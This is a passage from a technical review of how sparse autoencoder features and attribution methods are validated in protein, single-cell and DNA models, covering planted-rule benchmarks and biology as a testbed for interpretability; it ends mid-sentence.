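| 96 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 384 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The SAE features do slightly better than the plain activations when data are scarce, but the difference nearly disappears with 384 variants. With 24 variants, about two thirds of the difference comes from one protein, green fluorescent protein (GFP), where the correlation is 0.38 for the SAE features and 0.26 for the plain activations. Repeated runs with 24 variants also vary a lot, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.14 for the SAE features.

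Tsui and colleagues also made the task harder, for example by testing on mutations at positions absent from the training variants. Across all the tasks, the SAE features did better than both alternatives in 58% of cases. The team suggests that the SAE concentrates the useful information in fewer inputs, which reduces overfitting. That is plausible. A conservation score from the same alignments would be useful to add to the comparison, since it needs no measured variants.

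The researchers then increased the activation of the most predictive features to design new variants, and this produced the best variant in five of the six scans. In most cases, they scored the designs with a neural network trained on the scan data rather than by experiment. The exception was a scan of four positions in a bacterial protein called GB1, for which measurements of the designed combinations already existed. There the best of 50 SAE designs scored 3.89, but the best of 50 random variants came close at 3.61, while the best design from the plain activations scored 1.69. The difference between the SAE and random variants was clearer in the average scores, which were 0.67 for the SAE, 0.33 for random variants and 0.08 for the plain activations.

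Good predictions show that the features preserve information about fitness, but they do little to validate the meaning of any one feature, because the linear model combines thousands of them. Tsui and colleagues found that influential features in GFP activated on active-site residues, but they inspected only a few features of the best designs.

### Silencing genes in cells

CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) blocks a chosen gene from producing RNA, and sequencing then shows how the activity of other genes changes. Kendiukhov used a large CRISPRi dataset from K562 cells to test whether the features in his Geneformer atlas, about half of which have a database label, also reflect which genes regulate which. The test has three steps:

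1. Take 20 cells for each of 100 silenced genes, and run their expression profiles through Geneformer and the SAE for layer 11. Of these genes, 48 are transcription factors with known targets in the TRRUST database.
2. Find the features whose activation differs clearly from that in unperturbed cells.
3. For each transcription factor, test whether the top genes of these features include more of its TRRUST targets than chance would give.

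Silencing changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes, with an average of 2.5 features per gene. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6%) had a response that matched their known targets. The 95% confidence interval, about 2% to 17%, is well below the 30% that Kendiukhov had set as the threshold for success. The result is also close to chance, since a test with a 5% false-positive rate would pass 2.4 of 48 factors on average.

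K562 is a single cell line, so Kendiukhov trained another SAE on a mixture of K562, immune, kidney and lung cells. At layer 11, 5 of the 48 factors passed, up from 3, which is too small a change to count as an improvement. None of the 5 had passed before, but two sets of these sizes drawn at random from the 48 would have no factor in common 71% of the time.

Even a success in this test would be ambiguous, because Geneformer receives the expression profile of the perturbed cell. If silencing a transcription factor lowers the expression of its target genes, that drop is already in the input, and features for those genes can respond to it whether or not the model has learned anything about regulation. A stricter test would give the model an unperturbed cell, remove the factor from the input or ablate its features, and compare the predicted changes with the measured ones.

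The ablations in the same paper change the model instead, by removing features. The median ratio between the effects on labelled genes and other genes was 2.36, and the ratio exceeded 2 for 30 of the 50 features tested. The highest ratio, 114.5, was for a feature labelled as inhibiting cell differentiation, mainly because the average effect on other genes was close to zero (0.002, compared with −0.208 on the labelled genes). The ratio also ignores direction. Removing one feature for the mitotic spindle raised the model's scores for the labelled genes by 0.67, while removing another with the same label lowered them by 2.80.

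The ablation and CRISPRi results are compatible. Geneformer may use a feature to predict a group of genes that are active together, even if no gene in the group controls the others.

### Attention scores and simple gene statistics

Some researchers treat a high attention weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. A model's attention weights determine how much information each gene's position takes from every other position. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested whether these weights predict which genes change when a given gene is silenced.

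| Score used to rank genes | AUROC in K562 cells | AUROC in RPE1 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between the two genes' expression | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Variance of the responding gene's expression | 0.88 | 0.87 |

A gene's variance is the same whichever other gene is silenced, so it contains no information about regulation. It probably predicts the changes well because genes with variable expression are more likely to change after any perturbation. A model that combined variance, mean expression and how often a gene goes undetected had an AUROC of 0.895 in K562 cells. Adding attention lowered this by 0.0004. In RPE1 cells, a line from the human retina, the combined model had an AUROC of 0.942, and adding attention raised it by 0.0001.

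Validators should compare any feature that supposedly encodes regulation with the same baselines. They can also hold the responding gene fixed and test whether its score is higher for perturbations that affect that gene than for those that don't. Variance then has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because it gives the gene the same score for every perturbation.

The study also disabled attention heads, the units that compute the attention weights. Removing up to 50 of the heads that best matched TRRUST did not significantly lower the AUROC, whereas removing 20 random heads lowered it from 0.704 to 0.697. Removing all of layer 14's heads, or the feed-forward parts of layers 13 to 15, left it at exactly 0.704, which is also the AUROC of layer 13's attention weights. If the test used the attention weights from layer 13, changes to later parts of the network could not have affected them, so the layer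 14 and feed-forward results would provide no evidence about regulation.

### Model, SAE or reference network?

The low CRISPRi score could mean that Geneformer doesn't represent regulation, that the SAE failed to extract it, or that TRRUST is a poor reference to score against. Kendiukhov concludes from the mixed-tissue SAE that the model is the limiting factor, but the evidence does not yet settle which explanation is right.

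TRRUST lists only a fraction of real regulatory relationships, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, and a listed target may not respond in K562 cells. Even a perfect feature can therefore fail a check against TRRUST. Suppose, for example, that a factor controls 150 genes in K562 cells, TRRUST lists 15 of them, and a feature's 20 top genes are all real targets. Against a background of 5,000 genes, at least two of the 20 must be listed targets for a p-value below 0.05. This would happen 63% of the time, so about 30 of 48 such factors would pass. If only 5 of the 15 listed genes were real targets in K562 cells, the rate would fall to 13%, or about 6 factors, which is little better than the result for the features Kendiukhov tested.

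The attention study checked the quality of TRRUST's entries by keeping only the 58% with a known direction of regulation. The average AUROC for recovering a factor's targets hardly changed (0.68 compared with 0.69). This makes wrong entries a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out missing entries or entries that don't apply to K562 cells.

A companion paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), avoids TRRUST by comparing predicted effects between genes with the measured CRISPRi responses. Across 282,250 gene pairs, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effect sizes was 0.038. For 36 of 599 genes, the predicted targets were enriched for genes that responded, compared with about 30 expected by chance. TRRUST's gaps therefore can't fully explain the poor results.

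The predicted direction was correct in 56.4% of pairs, but this may not reflect knowledge of regulation. If 70% of the predictions and 66% of the measured changes were negative, predictions unrelated to the measurements would match them just as often.

These comparisons still don't show whether the model lacks the regulatory signal or the SAE fails to capture it. Both of Kendiukhov's SAEs have 4,608 features and keep 32 active at a time, so they may miss the same things. The K562 SAE leaves about 18% of the variance at layer 11 unexplained, and a weak regulatory signal could be in that remainder. The attention study doesn't depend on an SAE, but it covers only one part of the model's computation. Kendiukhov acknowledges that it also lacks a positive control showing that its tests would detect known regulation.

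Two further tests would narrow the explanations. The first, which the atlas paper does not report, applies the TRRUST enrichment test directly to the genes whose expression changed in the CRISPRi data. This test involves neither Geneformer nor an SAE, so if only a few of the 48 factors pass, the reference or the small number of cells is limiting the result. The second trains a probe on Geneformer's full activations in unperturbed cells to predict the measured responses, then tests it on transcription factors left out of training. If this probe beats the simple gene statistics but the same kind of probe on SAE features does not, the SAE has lost the information. If both probes fail on data where a known regulatory signal is detectable, the problem is more likely in Geneformer.

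## Synthetic sequences with planted regulatory rules

Gaps in TRRUST make it hard to say why so few of Kendiukhov's features matched a transcription factor's targets. Researchers can avoid such gaps by writing the regulatory rules themselves and generating data that follow them, so they have a complete list of what there is to find. Planted rules can also cover things that databases rarely record, such as two transcription factors switching on a gene only if their binding sites are a certain distance apart. Rules about how binding motifs must be arranged are called regulatory grammar.

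### Building a dataset

A typical DNA benchmark takes six steps:

1. Generate background sequences without any signal. Krismer, Hammelman and Gifford (2022), in *seqgra*, drew each base independently at its frequency in the human genome, about 29.6% each for A and T and 20.4% each for C and G.
2. Draw copies of each motif from its position weight matrix, which is like a JASPAR matrix but with probabilities instead of counts.
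3. Insert the copies as the rule requires. The rule can specify their spacing, order and orientation (which strand each lies on), and whether one motif has an effect without the other.
4. Label each sequence positive or negative according to the rule.
5. Record the motif, positions and strand of every planted copy.
6. Scan the backgrounds for accidental copies and discard the sequences that contain one.

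Sampling from the matrix makes the copies vary, as real binding sites do. If a motif has eight positions and the preferred base has a probability of 0.9 at each, only 43% of the copies will have the preferred base at all eight. A few copies will look so much like background that no method could find them, so even the best possible method may score slightly below 1.

Scanning for chance matches matters most for short motifs. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) estimates that over 12% of its random 500-base backgrounds would contain a perfect match to the six-base GATA motif by chance. Without the scan, about the same share of sequences labelled "no motif" would contain one.

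The choice of negative sequences determines which rules a dataset can test. In the same paper's dataset for the factor REST, every positive sequence contains both halves of the REST motif at one of seven permitted distances. A quarter of the negatives contain only the left half, a quarter only the right half, and the rest neither. No negative has both halves at a forbidden distance, so a network could classify every sequence correctly by detecting both halves, without learning the spacing rule.

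### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 4,000 sequences, of which 1,000 contain only motif A, 1,000 only motif B, 1,000 both, and 1,000 neither. Of the sequences with both motifs, 500 have the permitted spacing, and only those 500 are positive. A feature counts as active on a sequence if it is active at any position in it.

| The feature is active on | Active sequences | Precision | Recall | F1 against the label |
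|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 4,000 | 0.125 | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| Sequences with A | 2,000 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Sequences with A and B | 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Sequences with A and B at the permitted spacing | 500 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the concept is "motif A" instead of the label, the second feature has an F1 of 1.0. An SAE with one perfect feature for A and one for B therefore recovers the whole vocabulary, although neither feature carries information about spacing. The detector of A and B together also carries no information about spacing, but it passes InterPLM's cutoff of 0.5 against the label itself.

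The network's own accuracy can be misleading in the same way. A network that detects A and B at any distance has an AUROC of 0.93 on these data, because most negatives lack at least one motif. On only the 1,000 sequences that contain both motifs, its AUROC falls to 0.5, while a network that has learned the full rule still has an AUROC of 1.0.

*GBNet* describes a statistical method for finding regulatory rules and tests it on promoters with a planted spacing rule. The researchers took 114 yeast promoters, removed the existing copies of two motifs, PAC and RRPE, and planted new copies less than 40 bases apart in 40% to 80% of the promoters, depending on the dataset. *GBNet* reports that its method found the spacing rule in all five datasets and that a competing method, BBNet, found it in none. In the dataset with the fewest planted pairs, BBNet found only that PAC was present.

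To test a feature for cooperation between motifs, one can insert the motifs into the same set of random backgrounds and average the feature's activation over them. With f̄ as this average, the interaction is

$$I = \bar f(A,B) - \bar f(A) - \bar f(B) + \bar f(\text{neither})$$

It is zero if each motif contributes separately. Computing it at a permitted and at a forbidden distance tests for spacing as well.

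| Feature | A only | B only | Both, forbidden spacing | Both, permitted spacing | I, forbidden | I, permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Needs A and B at the permitted spacing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

F1 can't distinguish the second feature from the third, because at a threshold of 0.75 the additive feature is active on exactly the same sequences as the other. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* recommends inserting motifs into random backgrounds as a more direct test of SAE features than motif enrichment, and averaging over the backgrounds so that accidental patterns in any one of them don't affect the result. The simulator *inMOTIFin* (2025) can insert motif copies, or replace existing motifs in real sequences with background.

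### Why simple simulations mislead

Researchers first used planted motifs to test attribution methods, which score how much each base of a sequence contributes to a network's prediction. *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data* (2022) describes this as a popular check. Researchers usually compute the average precision of the attribution scores, with the planted positions as labels. This measures how well a method recovers the motifs. If a sequence contains motifs A and B, a method that highlights both gets a perfect score whether or not the network's prediction depends on the distance between them.

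In one early test, the positive sequences had a single TAL1 motif at a random place among 1,000 bases. A method based on GradCAM, which comes from image recognition, did well on a variant of this test. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, found that it did poorly on data closer to real DNA. They built these data from 400-base stretches of accessible DNA in five human cell types:

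1. Find the motifs that are enriched in DNA accessible in the chosen cell type, compared with DNA accessible only in others.
2. Locate all copies of these motifs in both sets.
3. Shuffle each sequence in a way that preserves the counts of adjacent base pairs, which destroys any undetected motifs.
4. Put the original copies back at their original positions.

The negatives use shuffled positive sequences as backgrounds, so a network can't tell the two sets apart by GC content. Both sets contain motifs, and a network has to use the motifs' combinations and positions to separate them.

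Prakash and colleagues trained two kinds of network on each of the five datasets, plus a simpler classifier, and compared 19 variants of attribution methods. DeepLIFT, which compares a sequence's effect on the network with that of a reference sequence, tended to do best. In-silico mutagenesis, which changes one base at a time and records the change in the output, usually came second.

GradCAM failed on the realistic data because it gives each first-layer filter, which scans the sequence for a short pattern, a single weight for the whole sequence. It computes this weight by averaging the filter's influence on the output over all positions. This works if the pattern has the same effect everywhere. The simple test required only recognising the TAL1 motif, whose core has six bases, so a single 8-base filter could do it. In the realistic data, a pattern's effect depends on its position and what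 is near it, and averaging discards that information. Prakash and colleagues found that GradCAM did worse in the network with 8-base filters than in the one with 19-base filters, which can more often hold a whole motif.

The added realism, however, leaves part of the ground truth unknown. Prakash and colleagues know where every planted motif lies, but the arrangement comes from real genomes, and nobody knows the rule that connects it to accessibility. Their data can test whether a method recovers motifs under difficult conditions, but not whether it recovers the grammar.

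*BaGGLS* (2025) looks directly for combinations of motifs. The study planted sets of motifs in sequences, trained five small networks to recognise the sets, and then fitted a statistical model to detect interactions between motifs in the networks' attribution scores. The sequences were scanned for 755 JASPAR motifs, which can form about 285,000 pairs, so searching for interactions involves many more candidates than searching for single motifs. The networks had an average AUC of 0.91. In the example with 4,000 sequences, a network insensitive to spacing would score higher than that, so an AUC of this size doesn't establish that a network has learned a grammar.

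### A simulated gene network

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, applied the same idea to gene expression. They simulated cells with 128 genes, each regulated by 10 others. The cell's state **x** changes over time as

$$d\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{A}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\gamma})\,dt + \text{noise}$$

The matrix **A** contains the strength and sign of every regulatory link, **b** sets the baseline, and **γ** is zero except at a perturbed gene. On average, the state settles where the bracket is zero, so a perturbation shifts it by −**A**⁻¹**γ**. This total effect includes indirect effects. For example, if gene 1 activates gene 2, which activates gene 3, silencing gene 1 lowers the expression of genes 2 and 3, although gene 1 directly regulates only gene 2. The vector **Aγ** gives the direct effects.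 Real perturbation experiments measure something like the total effect, while the simulation provides both the total and direct effects.

The researchers trained scGPT from scratch on 8 million simulated cells. They then combined it with a second network, STATE, and trained the pair on another 5 million unperturbed and 1 million perturbed cells to predict the effects of perturbing each gene. They attributed the predictions using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction backward through the network and divides it among the inputs. For each pair of genes, they computed two scores. The first measures how much the input that names the perturbed gene contributes to the other gene's predicted expression, and the second measures how much the perturbed gene's expression in the unperturbed cell contributes to it.

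For comparison, they rewired the true network 999 times so that each gene kept its number of regulators and targets. Compared with these rewired networks, the score based on gene expression recovered direct links modestly but significantly (p = 0.001, the lowest value possible with 999 networks). It did not recover the signs of the links or the total effects. The score based on the perturbation input did about as well as the model's predictions of which genes would change. Changes in the simulated cells themselves matched the true network much better than any score derived from the model.

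Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also simulated an analyst who knew, for each perturbed gene, only which of the six most strongly changed genes were direct targets. The attribution scores recovered these targets better than random targets or targets assigned to the wrong perturbation, but none did significantly better on the true network than on the rewired ones. The scores ranked strongly changed genes highly without distinguishing direct targets from indirect ones. Someone who used only the first two controls would have reported that the scores had discovered regulatory links.

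### SAE features and planted rules

No published study appears to have trained an SAE on a DNA model and scored its features against planted regulatory rules. Guan and colleagues scored features against JASPAR sites in a natural genome, where nobody has a full list of the rules.

The closest work uses artificial languages, whose grammar the experimenter also writes. Menon and Krueger (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained SAEs on models of three such languages, including a simplified English. Interpretable features often emerged, but the results depended heavily on the training settings. Some features that correlated with an input property had no causal effect on the model's computation. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) trained small transformers on a simplified English grammar and compared several SAE designs. In all but one design, features that were active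 together mixed different parts of speech, the basic categories of the grammar.

Other benchmarks plant directions in artificial activations without using a network. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) mixes 16,384 directions into 768 coordinates, arranges many of them in hierarchies, and scores each SAE feature by F1 against the planted direction it matches best. In a similar test by Korznikov and colleagues, three SAE designs recovered few of the directions, while a fourth, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one setting. All four SAEs had the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model. These benchmarks show whether an SAE can find existing directions, but they can't show whether a network trained on DNA would form a direction for a spacing rule.

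A study of planted DNA rules could borrow its controls from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which scores a perfect "oracle" SAE built from the planted directions alongside SAEs with random weights or shuffled directions. If a benchmark doesn't rank the oracle first and the random and shuffled SAEs last, its score is faulty. For DNA, the oracle would have one feature for motif A, one for motif B and one for the permitted combination. The study should also score several layers separately. A network may detect motifs early and combine them later, so the SAE hasn't necessarily failed if it finds no feature for the combination in an early layer.

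### The rule in the data and the rule in the network

The main objection to all these benchmarks is that experimenters know the rule that produced the data but not the rule the network learned. Board-game models have the same problem. Suppose a network trained on the REST data responds to both halves of the motif at any distance. An interpretation method that reports "both halves, any distance" describes the network correctly, but a benchmark that scores it against the planted rule will count this as an error. A method that reports the spacing rule will get a perfect score, although it describes the network incorrectly. A program that searches the sequences for patterns without using the network could also get a perfect score, so it makes a useful control.

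Prakash and colleagues suggest that in-silico mutagenesis may have scored below DeepLIFT because changing a single base is often too little to disrupt a motif. Some planted motifs may also have had no influence in their context, in which case the low attribution scores were correct.

High accuracy on held-out sequences doesn't show that a model learned the planted rules, because those sequences come from the same generator as the training data and can't distinguish rules that the training data couldn't. *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* also reports that test performance is a poor guide to which networks give reliable attribution maps.

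One response is to test the network on counterexamples, sequences for which the candidate rules give different answers. Suppose A always came before B in the worked example, with 5–10 bases between them in the positive sequences and 30–40 in the negative sequences that contain both.

| Test sequence | "A and B" | "A and B close together" | "A, then B after 5–10 bases" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 7 bases, B | Positive | Positive | Positive |
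| A, 35 bases, B | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| B, 7 bases, A | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| A, 2 bases, B | Positive | Positive | Negative |

The original data contain only the first two kinds of sequence, so they can't distinguish between the last two rules. If the network classifies the third and fourth kinds as positive, it has learned the looser rule, and an interpretation method should be scored against that rule.

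Counterexamples show how the network behaves but not how it produces that behaviour. It might have a separate detector for each of the six permitted distances, or one mechanism that covers the whole range. Leaving the 7-base distance out of the training data would help distinguish these, since a network with separate detectors should fail at that distance. But two different mechanisms can also produce the same outputs on every sequence tested.

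The other reply is to build the network by hand. Let a(p) be 1 if a copy of A starts at position p and 0 otherwise, and define b(p) the same way for B. A unit that computes

$$h_s(p) = \max\big(0,\; a(p) + b(p+s) - 1\big)$$

is 1 only if B starts exactly s bases after A. With one such unit for each permitted value of s, the network follows the spacing rule by a mechanism that its builder knows completely. The builder can then mix the units' values across the activation coordinates, so that no single neuron corresponds to a unit, and test whether an SAE recovers a, b and each h_s.

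If an SAE fails on a hand-built network, the SAE or its training is at fault. Success is weaker evidence, because training may produce mechanisms that no builder would think of. Hand-built networks are therefore useful for testing the interpretation method, but counterexamples are also useful because they narrow down what a trained network does.

In a related check, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed the input that identifies the perturbed gene. The correlation between predicted and true responses fell from 0.51 to 0.04, and the sizes of the resulting changes agreed well with the attribution scores (rank correlation 0.81). The attribution method therefore described the model's dependence on this input fairly accurately. The model itself was only moderately good, and its errors over all genes were larger than those of a baseline that predicts the same average profile for every perturbation.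 The weak match with the true network is thus probably due more to what the model failed to learn than to a fault in the attribution method.

### How far results carry over to real genomes

Krismer and colleagues tested whether results on simulated sequences predict results on real data. They simulated sequences in which the motifs of SOX2 and POU5F1, two factors that bind DNA as a pair, lie 0–3 bases apart, and trained two networks on them. One had filters long enough to cover both motifs, and the other had no built-in assumptions about the sequence. The network with long filters did better on both the simulated data and real ChIP-seq data for the two factors. On the real data, its predictions depended almost entirely on positions inside the motifs.

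This is a favourable case because it involves one pair of factors with a well-known spacing. Krismer and colleagues argue that a design that fails in simulation will rarely do better on noisier real data, and that a design may still fail on real data after succeeding in simulation. They also warn that good performance on both kinds of data doesn't show that the simulated rules resemble the real ones. By the same reasoning, a planted-rule benchmark is better suited to rejecting an interpretation method than to approving it.

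Planted rules are harder to use with large pretrained models. Evo 2 learned from natural genomes, so its features can't be expected to capture a rule that an experimenter invents. Researchers would have to train a new, probably much smaller, model on the synthetic sequences or continue training Evo 2 on them. Either way, the benchmark would test the SAE method on a different network from the one whose features they want to validate. They can still insert known motifs into random backgrounds and measure how Evo 2's existing features respond, but random DNA is unlike anything in its training data, so a feature may stay inactive there even if it works normally in a genome. Repeating the insertions in natural sequences that lack the motifs would show whether the background is responsible.

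## Can biology serve as a testbed for interpretability methods?

A benchmark with planted rules tests an interpretability method on a small network trained for the purpose. Some researchers who study biological models propose testing methods on those models instead, because the models learned from real data and biologists have already recorded much of what they could have learned. These researchers would rank methods by how well they recover known biology, then prefer the best ones for models without ground-truth annotations, especially language models.

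Let B(m) be the score of method m on a biological model, and T(m) the accuracy with which the same method describes a language model. For most pairs of methods, the proposal predicts that

$$B(m_1) > B(m_2) \;\Rightarrow\; T(m_1) > T(m_2)$$

Nobody can measure T directly, which is why researchers want a testbed, but it also makes the prediction hard to check.

### What a testbed needs

| Requirement | Biological models | Board-game models | Language models |
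|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent labels** | Mostly, though many are copies from similar sequences | Yes, they follow from the rules | Partly, since another language model often acts as judge |
| **Wide coverage** | Thousands of concepts, but many features match none | Every square of the board, plus some strategic ideas | About a hundred labelled tasks in a large benchmark |
| **Known negatives** | Rare outside large experiments | Complete | Only within the labelled tasks |
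| **Causal checks** | Changes to the model and to the organism | Changes to the model, whose correct effects follow from the rules | Changes to the model |
| **Cheap, open models** | From 8 million parameters | About 25 million parameters | From 70 million parameters |
| **Rankings that transfer to language models** | Untested | Partly tested | Not applicable |

As a testbed, biology is strongest on causal checks, because an experimenter can mutate a protein as well as change the network. It is weakest on transfer and on known negatives, meaning examples confirmed to lack a given property. Board games are the natural alternative because they have better labels and known negatives.

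### Board games

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on a chess model and as many on an Othello model. Both models receive only lists of moves, but a linear probe can recover the positions of the pieces from the models' activations. The researchers defined a yes-or-no label for each combination of piece and square, such as "knight on f3". A program can compute all 768 labels for chess and 128 for Othello without error.

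Each SAE received two scores, coverage and board reconstruction. For each label, coverage takes the best F1 that any single feature reaches, then averages these values over all labels. Board reconstruction first uses 1,000 games to find the features that indicate a label with precision of at least 0.95. It then uses whichever of these features are active to predict the positions in 1,000 other games, and computes the F1 of the predicted boards.

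| Score | SAE on a model with random weights | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chess, coverage** | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| **Chess, reconstruction** | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| **Othello, coverage** | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| **Othello, reconstruction** | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Coverage can be low while reconstruction is high because several features may share one label. If five features each detect a different fifth of the positions with a knight on f3, with no false positives, each has an F1 of only 0.33, but together they detect all of these positions.

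The coverage of 0.48 can't be due to missing labels, because the labels are complete, or to missing information, because the probe shows that the information is in the layer. Low F1 scores against Swiss-Prot may therefore partly reflect how SAEs divide up concepts, even where the annotations are good.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues caution that their scores depend on which properties they thought to include, and that results from two games may not generalise. Researchers still use the Othello model, for example in *From States to Dynamics* (2026). The model was trained on games of random legal moves, so learning strategy would not have helped it predict the next move. Biological models learn from messier data, so they resemble language models more closely in this respect.

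### What biology offers

Curators recorded most zinc fingers without knowing about ESM-2 or SAEs, so they could not have favoured one interpretability method over another. Researchers are also less able to read their own expectations into the data. Goodfire, in its research on how Evo 2 represents the tree of life, points out that nobody can intuit the meaning of a DNA sequence at a glance, as they can with text.

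Biological labels also exist at several levels of detail, which helps to detect a fault called feature absorption. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which presents eight metrics for SAEs trained on language models, describes how this fault arises. Since every pig is a mammal, an SAE can represent a pig with one active feature instead of two by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig" rather than "pig" and "mammal". *SAEBench* tests for absorption mainly with the first letters of words, where the categories are easy to list.

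The Gene Ontology already provides such hierarchies. Suppose a test set has 1,000 protein kinases, 200 of which are tyrosine kinases, and a feature is active only on the other 800. Its F1 for "protein kinase" is a high 0.89. Calculating recall for each subtype shows that the feature misses every tyrosine kinase, and searching for another feature that covers them would show whether absorption is the cause.

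Recall is also easier to measure in biology than in language. To measure how often a language model's watermelon feature fails to activate on text about watermelons, one needs more texts about watermelons. For each feature they tested, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages that activate the feature and had it write ten similar ones. They define the feature's sensitivity as the share of new passages that activate it.

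Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, so a feature can have a clear meaning and still fail to activate on half the texts that fit it. Poorly generated texts do not seem to explain these failures. Human raters who did not know where each text came from judged 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. However, the method has to exclude features that are rare or need a long context, which left only 2,061 of the 10,000 features sampled from one large SAE.

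Simon and Zou could measure the recall of feature 7653 by counting how many of the 45 tyrosine recombinases in their test set activated it. Missing annotations matter little here, because recall stays the same on average if curators miss sites at random. Recall differs slightly from sensitivity, which Tian and colleagues measure by comparing a feature with its own examples. A feature that reliably detects one subfamily therefore has high sensitivity but low recall against a label for the whole family.

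Finally, biologists can test predictions in the laboratory even when no database covers them. If a feature marks an unrecorded binding site, they can mutate the site and measure binding, whereas researchers studying a feature said to detect sarcasm can only ask more readers.

### Where biology differs from language

A protein benchmark hardly tests whether a method avoids features that respond to a single token. These features are easy to describe, and they can fill much of a language SAE's dictionary because a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more. A protein model has only 20 amino acids as its basic inputs.

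Another difference is that proteins belong to families whose members resemble one another through common descent, which is rare among sentences. Suppose a benchmark has 80 concepts that each belong to one family and 20 that occur in many families, such as signal peptides. Method A recovers 60 of the family concepts and 2 of the others, while method B recovers 40 and 15. Method A recovers more in total, 62 to 55, but method B is probably the better choice for a language model. Reporting the two groups separately would show this.

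The score can also reward a method just for agreeing with curators. *ProtSAE* trains on annotations, so it would have an unfair advantage over methods that use them only after training. A method that finds something real that curators haven't recorded gets no credit.

The SAE's training data also matters. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* uses the share of causally linked feature pairs that have a database term in common as one measure of biological quality. Training the SAE on several tissues raised this share by 16 percentage points with the same model. A fair ranking of methods would need to use the same SAE training data throughout.

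### Interpreting the model or the world

An interpretability method is supposed to describe a network's computations, but databases describe organisms. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf argue in *From Observation to Insight* (2026) that interpretability research is about "the model, not the world". They accept that SAEs have recovered binding sites and structural motifs from protein models, but they cite evidence that attention in single-cell models reflects co-expression and that these models do not outperform simple baselines at predicting perturbation effects.

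In Posner and colleagues' clearest example, models trained on planetary orbits predicted the planets' paths accurately, but probing found no sign that they had learned Newton's laws. Posner and colleagues conclude that interpretability methods can't extract mechanisms a model never learned, and that training has to encourage models to learn them. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), an article about brain science, draws a similar lesson from what appears to be the same orbit study, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

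The single-cell example is less settled than they suggest, because we can't yet tell from the CRISPRi results whether the fault lies in the model, the SAE or the reference database. But the general problem is serious for a testbed, because a correct method can get a low score. Suppose a model has learned only which genes are active together. Method A reports groups of co-active genes, and method B, tuned on TRRUST, reports links between transcription factors and their targets. A benchmark based on TRRUST would rank B first, even though A describes the model correctly.

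One partial remedy is to score only the concepts that a linear probe can read from the layer, and to divide the best feature's F1 by the probe's. The interpretability method is then not penalized for concepts that the layer does not contain. The ratio is 0.49 for chess (0.48/0.98), and 0.86 for helices and 0.62 for strands in Boltz-1's trunk. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so ablations are still needed to find out what the model relies on.

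### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs have mostly failed at tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance. They cite an evaluation on 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers trained on SAE features did not outperform classifiers trained on the original activations. They find this unsurprising, because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the activation it approximates. In another evaluation, prompting and fine-tuning were better than SAEs at making a model write about a chosen concept.

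The successes they describe are on tasks where the answer is itself a concept, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline. They discuss two in detail, so the pattern rests on few studies. They also acknowledge that SAEs have recently done better on known concepts.

If they are right, most biological scores measure the wrong ability. InterPLM starts from a list of Swiss-Prot concepts and looks for a feature that matches each one. When the concepts are known in advance, researchers can train a probe instead, and in the board-game experiments probes easily outperformed the features.

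Biology could also test whether interpretability methods can discover concepts, provided the organisers of the test withhold the answer. They could give developers 1,000 proteins that cells secrete and 1,000 that they don't, without saying what distinguishes the groups, and ask for the five features that separate them best. The organisers would then check whether any of these features marks signal peptides. A probe could also separate the two groups, but it would not explain what distinguishes them. The test fits Peng and colleagues' definition of an unknown concept as one that the person asking can't name beforehand, even if others understand it well.

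### How reliable are the text benchmarks?

The case for a biological testbed is stronger if existing text benchmarks are poor. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues scored more than 200 language-model SAEs of seven designs and found that the design that reconstructed activations best was often not the best on other metrics. For example, Matryoshka SAEs were less accurate at reconstruction than TopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight metrics.

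An audit published in 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, casts doubt on two of those five. Both metrics involve removing features from the SAE's output:

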